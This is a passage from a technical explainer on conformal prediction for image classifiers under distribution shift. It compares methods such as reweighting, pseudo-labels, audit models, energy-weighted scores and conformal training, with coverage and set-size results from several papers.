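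Coverage can fail even if the images of each class look the same as before, because overall coverage depends on how common each class is. For example, if coverage is 97% for normal tissue and 83% for tumors, overall coverage is 90% when the two classes are equally common and 84.4% when nine in ten images show tumors. Mehrtens and colleagues resampled the test images from the familiar centers to change the proportions of tumor and normal tissue, and coverage again missed its target.

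Shifts in class frequency alone are easier to repair. A hospital that knows from its records how common each condition is can resample or weight the calibration set to match, as Mehrtens and colleagues recommend. Setting a separate threshold for each class also works, because these shifts don't change the distribution of scores within each class. Han and colleagues confirmed in a controlled test that coverage stays close to the target with class thresholds.

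### Long APS sets on altered versions of ImageNet

Fillioux and colleagues calibrated conformal prediction on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a 90% target, then tested it on four variants. Besides ImageNet-V2, these were ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-A, 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The results for DINOv2-B were as follows, with the average set size in brackets:

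| Test images | LAC | RAPS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.0% (1.36) | 90.0% (1.67) | 90.0% (7.50) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.9% (1.38) | 88.1% (1.74) | 89.2% (9.47) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 88.4% (1.35) | 89.3% (1.91) | 90.4% (10.90) |
| ImageNet-R | 86.7% (1.31) | 87.9% (1.94) | 91.0% (7.49) |
| ImageNet-A | 64.6% (1.63) | 73.4% (3.55) | 89.7% (25.30) |

On ImageNet-R, LAC's coverage fell and its sets became slightly smaller. On ImageNet-A, its coverage fell by 25 percentage points, while its average set size grew by about a quarter of a label. That average size is uncertain, since the paper reports it as 1.63 ± 1.76. APS kept nearly all of its coverage throughout, but it needed 25 labels per image on ImageNet-A.

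APS probably reacts more strongly because its threshold is close to a total probability of 1. If confidence drops even moderately, the set needs many low-ranked labels to reach that total. RAPS sets can't grow in the same way because the penalty for long sets limits their size. With the values from the fox example ($\lambda = 0.1$, $k_{\mathrm{reg}} = 1$ and a threshold of 1.00), the penalty alone reaches the threshold at the eleventh-ranked label, so no set can hold more than ten labels, however unfamiliar the image is.

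With these networks, APS sets tend to grow when the images change, but they don't always. For CLIP on ImageNet-V2, the average APS set shrank from 9.50 labels to 6.79, and coverage fell to 86.4%, lower than with LAC or RAPS. Coverage can also be low when sets grow. With VICReg, a convolutional network that learns from images without labels, the average LAC set grew from 3.08 labels to 8.43 on ImageNet-A, which an operator would have noticed, but coverage was still only 53.1%.

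On ImageNet-A, the worst class had 0% coverage with all three scores and all three networks, even where APS had overall coverage near or above 90%. Chance may contribute to this result, because ImageNet-A has fewer than 40 images per class on average.

### Confidence calibration can backfire

A temperature fitted to familiar images, like a conformal threshold, can fail when the images change. Hekler and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The older networks became extremely overconfident as severity increased. The newer ones, which are underconfident on uncorrupted images, had lower ECE on corrupted images because their accuracy fell towards their confidence. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe corruption.

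Hekler and colleagues then applied confidence calibration methods fitted to clean images. These improved the newer networks' calibration under mild corruption, but the benefit faded as the corruption got worse. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no recalibration. The other three methods also made calibration worse at those levels. Temperature scaling sharpens an underconfident network's probabilities, which corrects its underconfidence on clean images but makes it too confident on badly corrupted ones.

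The results on real photographs were similar. Confidence calibration improved ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and it worsened EVA's on both. ResNet and ViT improved on both, though less on ImageNet-A. Even when calibration worsened their ECE, the newer networks generally still had lower ECE than the older ones. Hekler and colleagues measured confidence rather than prediction sets, but the same sharpening would probably make APS sets smaller on unfamiliar images, where APS relies on sets becoming larger.

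### Reweighting the calibration images

If the deployed images are of the same kinds as the calibration images but in different proportions, reweighting the calibration set can still give a suitable threshold. In the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard calibration images, LAC covered 97% of the easy images and 62.5% of the hard ones. If half the deployed images are hard, coverage falls to about 80%. Reweighting counts each hard calibration image 2.5 times and each easy one 0.625 times, so both kinds contribute equally. The threshold then rises until coverage of the new mixture is 90%, for instance with 98% of the easy images and 82% of the hard ones covered.

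In general, the weight $w(x)$ is how common an image like $x$ is in deployment, divided by how common it is in the calibration set. For a new image $x$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl(w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\Bigr)$$

When all weights equal 1, this is the ordinary rule. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced the method in 2019 and proved that it restores coverage under covariate shift, where the mixture of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image doesn't. The calibration set must also include every kind of image that occurs in deployment, because weighting can't make up for missing ones.

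The weights are hard to obtain for photographs because they require comparing two distributions over many thousands of pixels. The covariate shift assumption may also be wrong. A new scanner can change how each class looks, and Siahkali and colleagues point out that reweighting by image frequency is then generally not enough.

The sets grow as much as the harder mixture requires, which can be a lot for an overconfident network. In the example, the cut-off falls from 0.10 towards 0.001, the value that would cover 90% of the hard images.

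### Adapting to a new mixture of known domains

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, avoid comparing images pixel by pixel. They assume that the deployed images come from $K$ known domains, such as five hospitals, in unknown proportions. A domain classifier estimates the probability $\hat\lambda_k$ that a new image comes from domain $k$. If $m_k(q)$ of that domain's $n_k$ calibration images score at or below $q$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ with

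$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\lambda_k\, \frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

An image that almost certainly comes from a difficult hospital therefore gets nearly the threshold that hospital would need on its own. The coverage guarantee requires accurate domain probabilities, so confidence calibration matters directly here. Wang and colleagues calibrate the domain classifier with a form of temperature scaling. Another version averages the domain probabilities over a batch of new images and uses one threshold for all of them, so only the averages have to be accurate.

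The experiments tested both versions on ImageNet, using 26 domains of three classes each, a Vision Transformer, the LAC score and a 95% coverage target. On 100 random mixtures of the domains, most of them dominated by a few domains, standard conformal prediction often missed the target, while both new versions kept coverage close to it. Using the hardest domain's threshold for every image raised coverage far above 95%, which made the sets unnecessarily large.

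If the domains are unknown, another version uses only the 10% of calibration images most similar to the new image and weights them by similarity. It reached the target in most of the mixtures, but it has no proven guarantee. None of these versions helps with a new hospital, because the domain classifier has to divide that hospital's images among the old hospitals.

Another approach assumes a limit on the size of the shift and calibrates for the worst shift within it. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares five such methods on ImageNet-C. These methods kept higher coverage than standard conformal prediction, which failed at every severity. But with a fixed limit, they also failed when the corruption was severe enough, and raising the limit made the prediction sets larger.

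### Using the network's own labels

Unlabelled images from the new setting are usually plentiful, but computing a new threshold from pseudo-labels, which treat the network's top label for each image as the true one, works badly. Siahkali and colleagues explain that the top label has the lowest score of any label, so the threshold comes out too low. With their score, every set then contains one label or none, and coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy.

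The improved version keeps the pseudo-label if the entropy of the network's output is low and replaces it with a random label if the entropy is high. Random labels usually have higher scores, which raise the threshold. Labelled images from the old setting determine the entropy cutoff. The table gives coverage for an 80% target, with the average set size in brackets. The last column shows the results that newly labelled images would give.

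| Dataset | Noise strength | Old threshold | Plain pseudo-labels | Improved version | New true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 75.9% (0.91) | 70.0% (0.79) | 90.1% (1.46) | 80.2% (1.02) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 51.5% (0.86) | 49.5% (0.80) | 90.9% (3.84) | 79.8% (2.34) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30.0% (0.83) | 29.1% (0.79) | 78.4% (4.84) | 80.0% (5.06) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 75.4% (4.52) | 42.0% (0.80) | 93.1% (15.23) | 79.6% (5.76) |
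| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 56.0% (5.01) | 26.4% (0.81) | 86.1% (24.56) | 79.7% (17.05) |

The improved version recovered most of the lost coverage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it often overshot the target and made the sets much larger than necessary. On MNIST with the strongest noise, its coverage reached only 52.5%. The theory assumes that label frequencies stay the same and that the images of each class change by a limited amount. Even then, the guaranteed coverage is below the target by an amount that depends on the network's errors and the size of the shift.

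This method is especially vulnerable to overconfidence. If the network misclassifies unfamiliar images with low-entropy outputs, the method keeps the wrong pseudo-labels and the threshold stays too low.

Unlabelled images can also help to estimate how much coverage is lost. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* bounds this loss by scoring the new images with two sets of invented labels. One set is random, as if the network's outputs contained no information, and the other comes from the softmax probabilities, as if they were correct. According to the paper, the bounds may be loose if nothing is known about the shift.

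### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Labelled images from the new setting can be used to predict the network's errors as well as to recompute the threshold. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use some of these images to train a second model, the audit model, which predicts whether the original network's top label is correct. The audit model can use the image and the network's confidence and internal features, so it may detect errors that the softmax probabilities don't reveal. They use the remaining labelled images to set the conformal threshold.

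With two classes, the top label gets the audit model's estimate $\hat r$ as its new probability, and the other label gets $1 - \hat r$. Conformal prediction then proceeds as usual. If the network gives "normal" a probability of 0.99 but the audit model estimates only a 60% chance that this label is correct, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40, and the prediction set is much more likely to include "tumor".

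Zhou and colleagues tested this on CAMELYON17 with 90% of the images from the training hospital and 10% from another, using 200 to 2,000 labelled images from the mixture. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, because the calibration images came from the same mixture as the test images. But on images where the original network was unreliable, the coverage of standard conformal prediction was well below 90%, with or without temperature scaling. The audit model raised coverage on those images while keeping the sets about as small on average. Retraining the network on the new images produced larger sets that didn't distinguish reliable from unreliable predictions.

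Another version uses the audit model's estimates to sort images into groups, then uses the method of Gibbs and colleagues to give each group its own coverage guarantee. The protection for truly unreliable images depends on how well the audit model sorts them. For example, if the target is 90%, 20% of images are truly unreliable, and the audit model puts 2% of all images in the wrong group, the guarantee for the unreliable images falls to 79%. Zhou and colleagues name this dependence as the main limitation, since the audit model may be poor when there are few labelled images and some must be kept for calibration.

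Labels may also arrive continually, as when a later test confirms each diagnosis. Adaptive conformal inference then raises the threshold after a prediction set omits the true label and lowers it slightly after a set includes it. In Lee's three worst supply-chain tasks, the method recovered between 47 and 72 percentage points of coverage. But in one of them, the sets grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 possible labels.

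Reliable coverage for every class requires many new labels. Han and colleagues derive the minimum number of labelled images per class needed for finite thresholds, with a chosen certainty that all the thresholds are valid at once. For 90% target coverage and 90% certainty, the minimum is 47 images per class with seven skin diagnoses and 94 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If dermatofibromas are as rare in the new clinic as in HAM10K, finding 47 of them would mean labelling about 4,100 images. Estimating the thresholds twice as precisely takes about four times as many labels.

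## Changing the score or the training so that set size follows difficulty

Training an audit model takes new labelled images, but logits provide extra information that every classifier already computes. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar and colleagues use the logits to adjust each image's nonconformity scores. Other researchers instead train the network so that its probabilities suit conformal prediction.

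### What softmax discards

Adding 10 to each of the fox photograph's logits, giving 12.49, 11.61, 10.70 and 10, would not change its softmax probabilities. If the overall level of the logits is related to how familiar an image is, softmax discards that information.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues recover it with the Helmholtz free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics:

$$F(x) = -\tau \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/\tau}$$

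Here $\tau$ is a temperature separate from the one in the softmax. Large logits make $F$ very negative, so the negative energy, $-F(x)$, is easier to think about. With $\tau = 1$, it is 3.00 for the original fox logits and 13.00 for the larger ones. The negative energy is at least the top logit and at most $\tau \ln K$ above it, so it mostly reflects the size of the top logit.

Two CIFAR-100 images show why this might help. A ResNet-56 classified one correctly with a confidence of 1.0. It had a confidence of 0.998 on the other, but ranked the true label 27th. The images' negative energies, 32.49 and 14.08, differed much more clearly than the confidences.

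### A separate threshold for each image

The method multiplies every APS or RAPS score of an image by a weight that grows with the negative energy:

$$s_{\mathrm{energy}}(x,y) = s(x,y)\cdot G(x), \qquad G(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{-\beta F(x)}\bigr)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the value used in the experiments, $G(x)$ is almost equal to $-F(x)$ unless $-F(x)$ is close to zero or negative. The logarithm keeps the weight positive, because a negative weight would reverse the order of the labels.

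Conformal prediction then computes a threshold $\hat q_G$ from the weighted calibration scores. Since $G(x)$ is positive, dividing by it gives an equivalent rule for the original scores:

$$s(x,y)\,G(x) \le \hat q_G \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s(x,y) \le \frac{\hat q_G}{G(x)}$$

Each image therefore gets its own threshold, which is low when the negative energy is high. Marginal coverage still holds, because the same fixed function computes the weights for calibration images and new ones.

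Suppose $\hat q_G$ is 28 for weighted APS scores. The first CIFAR-100 image then has a threshold of 28/32.49 = 0.86, and the second has a threshold of 28/14.08 = 1.99. APS scores never exceed 1, so the second image's prediction set contains all 100 labels. The first image's set contains only its top label, or is empty if the random term is high.

$\tau$ can moderate this extreme outcome. As $\tau$ grows, the weights of different images become nearly equal, and the sets return to what they were without energy. Akhavan Attar and colleagues tuned $\tau$, and they tuned the softmax temperature both with and without energy. Anyone who does the same should use labelled images that aren't in the calibration set.

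### Results at different coverage targets

The benefit depends heavily on the coverage target. The table shows average set sizes for the ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, without energy and then with it. LAC needs a slightly different formula, which divides the softmax probability by the weight.

| Coverage target | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.54 → 2.52 | 3.17 → 3.16 | 3.13 → 3.13 |
| 95% | 5.26 → 5.21 | 6.91 → 6.49 | 8.17 → 6.18 |
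| 97.5% | 9.50 → 9.09 | 13.29 → 11.48 | 16.38 → 11.34 |
| 99% | 21.14 → 20.65 | 25.79 → 22.90 | 30.88 → 23.63 |

At the common 90% target, energy made no real difference here, but it reduced the average APS set from 7.56 labels to 7.11 on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of place. The larger gains at strict targets make sense because covering the hardest images requires a threshold that also adds many unnecessary labels to the sets of easy images, and energy can remove some of those labels.

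The gains also varied between networks. Across 16 ImageNet networks with a 95% target, the average APS set shrank from 7.98 labels to 6.87. ShuffleNet, a small network, improved most, from 19.17 to 14.79, while the sets of two Swin Transformers grew very slightly. Weighting the scores by entropy instead of energy made APS sets larger for a ResNet-50, from 4.01 labels to 4.99. Entropy is calculated from the softmax probabilities, so it's close to zero for both CIFAR-100 images above.

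If only average set size matters, energy-weighted APS and RAPS are hard to recommend. LAC without energy weighting had smaller average sets than either in all 12 combinations of three datasets and four coverage targets. On ImageNet with a 99% target, LAC averaged 14.79 labels per set, compared with 32.93 for energy-weighted APS.

### Whether the sets follow difficulty

Akhavan Attar and colleagues also sorted the ImageNet test images by the rank of the true label, which is 1 if the network is right and higher the worse its mistake. These are the average set sizes for a ResNet-50 with a 99% target. (The LAC figures in the last row combine three narrower groups.)

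| Rank of the true label | Images | APS | APS with energy | LAC | LAC with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,990 | 39.1 | 32.3 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| 2–3 | 2,547 | 38.4 | 35.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
| 4–6 | 638 | 37.9 | 36.5 | 32.1 | 33.0 |
| 7–10 | 306 | 37.7 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 11–100 | 453 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 46.9 | 50.9 |

Without energy, APS gave slightly longer sets to the images that the network classified correctly, so a long set was, if anything, a sign of an easy image. Adding energy reversed this, mainly by shortening the sets of easy images. The sets of the hardest images hardly changed, and coverage stayed at 76% for images whose true label ranked 11th to 100th. With or without energy, APS missed the true label in all 66 images where it ranked below 100th.

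The APS baseline may have been unusually poor at separating easy images from hard ones. APS produces sets of nearly equal size at a very high temperature, and tuning may have selected such a temperature.

LAC did much better at this, although Akhavan Attar and colleagues describe it as non-adaptive. Even without energy, it gave more than four times as many labels to images in the last row as to those in the first. Energy increased the ratio to about 5.5, but coverage of the hardest images again barely changed.

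### Rare classes and unfamiliar images

Networks tend to have smaller logits for classes with few training images, so energy should make the sets for rare classes larger. To test this, Akhavan Attar and colleagues trained networks on versions of CIFAR-100 in which the number of images per class falls steadily from the first class to the last. When the last class had about 61% as many images as the first, energy reduced the average APS set from 17.22 labels to 13.30 at a 95% target. When the last class had only about 5% as many, energy reduced the average only slightly, from 44.45 labels to 42.40.

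In those tests, the calibration and test sets were balanced across classes. In another test, both sets had the same imbalance as the training data. With the most severe imbalance and a 90% target, coverage averaged over the classes was 88% for ordinary APS and 87% with energy, which gives no sign that energy helped rare classes. Weighting the scores by class frequency raised this figure to 93%, but nearly doubled the average set size, from 25.6 labels to 48.5. These results are weak evidence either way, because overall coverage was only about 85% for APS with and without energy, which suggests that the calibration and test images weren't exchangeable.

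Energy had its largest effect on images unlike anything in the training data. Akhavan Attar and colleagues gave Places365 photographs to the CIFAR-100 network, which has no suitable labels for most of them. With a 90% target, adding energy increased the average APS set from 6.18 labels to 86.76 out of 100, which is large enough for a reader to tell that something is wrong. Sets for ordinary CIFAR-100 images stayed at about 3 labels.

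RAPS sets for the same photographs grew only from 3.70 to 5.53 labels, probably because of the rank penalty, as on ImageNet-A. With the settings in this experiment, a RAPS set includes every label only if the image's threshold is above 20, compared with 1 for APS. The choice of score therefore matters more than energy does if the sets are meant to indicate that an image is unfamiliar.

### When energy can mislead

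The method assumes that hard images have lower negative energy, but this assumption can fail for confident errors. Suppose a network misclassifies an image with a top logit of 32 and a confidence near 1. The negative energy is then at least 32, so the image gets a low threshold like that of the easy image above, and its prediction set is either empty or contains only the wrong label. Energy helps with a confident error only when the image's logits are smaller than those of correct predictions.

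Akhavan Attar and colleagues offer a proof that negative energy falls, on average, as the true label's rank gets worse. The proof assumes that the network is well calibrated, which an overconfident network is not, and that it is more confident when it is right. The proof also compares only correct predictions with errors, so it doesn't show that negative energy is lower when the true label ranks 27th than when it ranks second.

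The link between energy and familiarity is also uncertain. The paper treats $e^{-F(x)/\tau}$ as proportional to the probability of seeing image $x$, but ordinary training never fits that quantity to the images. Cross-entropy depends only on softmax probabilities, so adding 10 to all the logits of one image leaves its loss unchanged. Training therefore does not directly lower the overall level of the logits for unfamiliar images.

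With $\tau = 1$, a little algebra separates the negative energy into two parts:

$$-F(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(-\ln \hat\pi_k(x)\bigr)$$

Softmax discards only the first part, the average logit, which is 1.20 for the fox photograph. The second part, 1.80, can be calculated from the probabilities as long as rounding hasn't destroyed the smallest ones. If the average logit hardly varies between images, the benefit of energy comes from very small probabilities that confidence and APS almost ignore. Subtracting each image's average logit before computing the energy would show which part produces the benefit.

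### Training for evenly spread scores

Retraining can correct errors in the logits themselves. Einbinder, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *Training Uncertainty-Aware Classifiers with Conformalized Deep Learning*, start from a property of the randomized version of APS. If the softmax probabilities were the true ones, a threshold of 0.7 would give exactly 70% coverage, and likewise for every other threshold, so the scores of the true labels would be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

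An overconfident network breaks this pattern. In the earlier example with 950 correct images and 50 confident errors, nearly 10% of the scores are above 0.95 instead of the expected 5%.

Einbinder and colleagues add a penalty for such departures to the usual loss. They divide the training images into two parts, $I_1$ and $I_2$, and minimise

$$\ell = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{cross-entropy}}(I_1) + \lambda \sup_{0 \le w \le 1} \bigl|\hat F_{I_2}(w) - w\bigr|$$

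where $\hat F_{I_2}(w)$ is the share of true-label scores in the second part that are at or below $w$. The penalty is the largest gap between this share and the even spread, about 0.05 in the example. Computing it involves sorting, which has no useful gradient, so the training uses a smooth approximation.

The penalty has to be combined with cross-entropy, because a network that returned the overall class frequencies for every image would also have evenly spread scores. Cross-entropy makes the network distinguish between images. An even spread over the whole dataset also doesn't ensure an even spread for each kind of image.

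Einbinder and colleagues' main image experiment used CIFAR-10, with rectangles erased from 20% of the calibration and test images. For one corrupted photograph of a dog, a network trained with cross-entropy gave deer a probability of 0.99, while the new method gave dog 0.34 and cat 0.32. The table shows the results for a 90% target after training on 45,000 images. Figures before the slash are for intact images, and those after it are for corrupted ones. Early stopping means keeping the version of the network with the best validation accuracy.

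| Training | Coverage | Average set size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, full training | 92% / 84% | 3.30 / 4.43 | 68% / 43% |
| New loss, full training | 90% / 90% | 1.41 / 5.95 | 81% / 35% |
| Cross-entropy, early stopping | 92% / 81% | 1.50 / 5.05 | 82% / 36% |
| New loss, early stopping | 90% / 87% | 1.41 / 6.09 | 81% / 35% |

The comparison after full training overstates the benefit of the new loss, because the cross-entropy network had overfitted and lost much of its accuracy on intact images. With early stopping, accuracy was about equal, and the new loss still raised coverage of corrupted images from 81% to 87%. It also made sets larger for corrupted images and slightly smaller for intact ones, so set size followed difficulty more closely. But judged by average set size over all images, the new loss would look slightly worse, at about 2.3 labels against 2.2.

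Training took about 20 hours instead of 11, and the method needs many training images to be worthwhile. It can also reduce accuracy. On credit card data with an 80% coverage target, full training with the new loss raised coverage of customers who defaulted from 51% to 60% but also raised classification error from 26% to 33%.

### Training for small sets

Other researchers have trained classifiers to produce smaller sets. In *Training conformal predictors*, Colombo and Vovk (2020) tried this on a two-class problem with handwritten digits by minimising the sum of the wrong labels' p-values. A label's p-value is essentially the error rate at which it drops out of the set, so a low sum means wrong labels drop out at low error rates. Their model had only one adjustable parameter, so they could search nearly all its values.

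*Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to neural networks with a method called Conformal Training. Each training step uses half of a small batch of images to compute a threshold and the other half to build prediction sets, then adjusts the network to make those sets smaller.

A label is normally either in the set or not, which gives the training no gradient to follow. Conformal Training replaces this with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. If $e_k$ is the logarithm of label $k$'s softmax probability and $q$ is the threshold, the membership and the size loss are

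$$c_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(e_k - q)/T}}, \qquad \Omega = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k - 1\Bigr)$$

With a threshold of −2 (a probability of 0.135) and $T = 0.5$, the fox photograph has memberships of 0.95 for fox, 0.77 for wolf, 0.35 for dog and 0.12 for cat. The ordinary set would be {fox, wolf}. The memberships sum to 2.2, and the loss is 1.2 because we subtract 1 so that a set with one label has zero loss.

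Training has to recompute the threshold at every step. If the threshold were fixed, the network could shrink its sets by lowering every label's score, and ordinary calibration would undo the change afterwards. After training, Stutz and colleagues discard these thresholds and run conformal prediction on a separate calibration set, so the usual coverage guarantee holds.

With a 99% target on CIFAR-100, the best version reduced the average APS set from 16.62 labels to 12.73. The average LAC set shrank only from 10.63 to 10.44, so ordinary LAC again gave smaller sets than the improved APS. Stutz and colleagues retrained only a final linear layer for this dataset, which probably limited the gain. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the average LAC set shrank from 2.05 labels to 1.67. Accuracy could be 2–6% lower when they trained a whole network from scratch.

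Conformal Training can also control which labels appear together. On CIFAR-100, 40% of the sets for human-made objects also contained a natural one. Adding a penalty reduced this to 16%, but the average set grew to 16.5 labels. This tradeoff could be worthwhile in medicine, where a set that mixes harmless and dangerous conditions may lead to unnecessary tests.

A loss based on average set size doesn't directly train the network to give larger sets to harder images. Einbinder and colleagues nevertheless found little difference in practice between such a loss and their own. They couldn't get the original code, so they built a hybrid that trains for small sets. With early stopping, its sets covered 86% of the corrupted images and averaged 5.30 labels. Their own loss had almost the same coverage but used more labels.

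### Later training methods

More recent work has tried to prevent the gains from going mainly to common classes. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate size penalty for each class, because earlier methods, which applied one penalty to every class, gave rare classes larger sets and lower coverage on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. Trying even five values per class would require $5^{1000}$ combinations on ImageNet, so the penalties are adjusted during training, according to how far each class's average set size exceeds a chosen size.

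They report smaller sets and more even coverage across classes than earlier training methods, including on ImageNet. But all classes have the same size limit, even if some are harder to recognise. This pushes the network to learn the harder classes better, but it also discourages the larger sets that would show those classes are hard.

Two methods change other parts of the training objective. According to Marani and colleagues, *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) learns the threshold by solving a separate optimisation problem instead of estimating it from each small batch. *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs* (2025) explicitly optimises the balance between set size and conditional coverage, which is closer to what a reader of prediction sets needs.

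Large pretrained models may make full retraining unnecessary. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) keeps CLIP fixed and fits only a simple classifier on top of it. The method uses the same labelled images for fitting and calibration, which split conformal prediction doesn't allow. To keep the guarantee, it must refit the classifier for each new image with each candidate label attached, which would normally mean 1,000 refits per image on ImageNet.

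Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu avoid most of this work by first removing unlikely labels with CLIP's original captions. The true label is lost only if either step removes it, so a 10% error rate can be split into 0.5% for the first step and 9.5% for the second. With a fast formula for the refits, the method adds about 30 milliseconds per ImageNet image. They report small sets and coverage that varies less from one calibration set to another, but their method doesn't specifically aim to make set size follow difficulty.

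### Choosing between the repairs

The repairs differ in what they need and in what they improve:

| Repair | What it needs | Average set size | Link between size and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy weighting | Logits and labelled images for tuning | Little change at 90%, smaller APS and RAPS sets at stricter targets | Shorter sets for easy images, much longer APS sets for unfamiliar ones |
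| Evenly spread scores | Retraining and many training images | About the same with early stopping | Longer sets and better coverage for corrupted images |
| Conformal Training | Retraining, at least of the final layer | Clearly smaller for APS, often only slightly for LAC | Not a direct goal |
| Separate class penalties | Retraining | Smaller | More even coverage across classes, but one size limit for all |

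LAC is a good first choice for someone who can't retrain the network and wants short sets. It needs only softmax probabilities, whereas energy weighting needs the logits, which a commercial service may not provide. ConfTS also shortens APS sets without retraining, but it may make coverage less even. If the main worry is unfamiliar images, energy-weighted APS is more promising, provided the network's logits are smaller for those images. A developer can check this on a few hundred examples before relying on the method.

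Only retraining can change the logits of a confident error, and the best evidence that it helps comes from the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Even there, after early stopping, the sets missed the true label for about one corrupted image in eight. These studies judge prediction sets mainly by size and coverage, and it is still unclear whether any of these changes would make set size a better way to detect errors than plain confidence.
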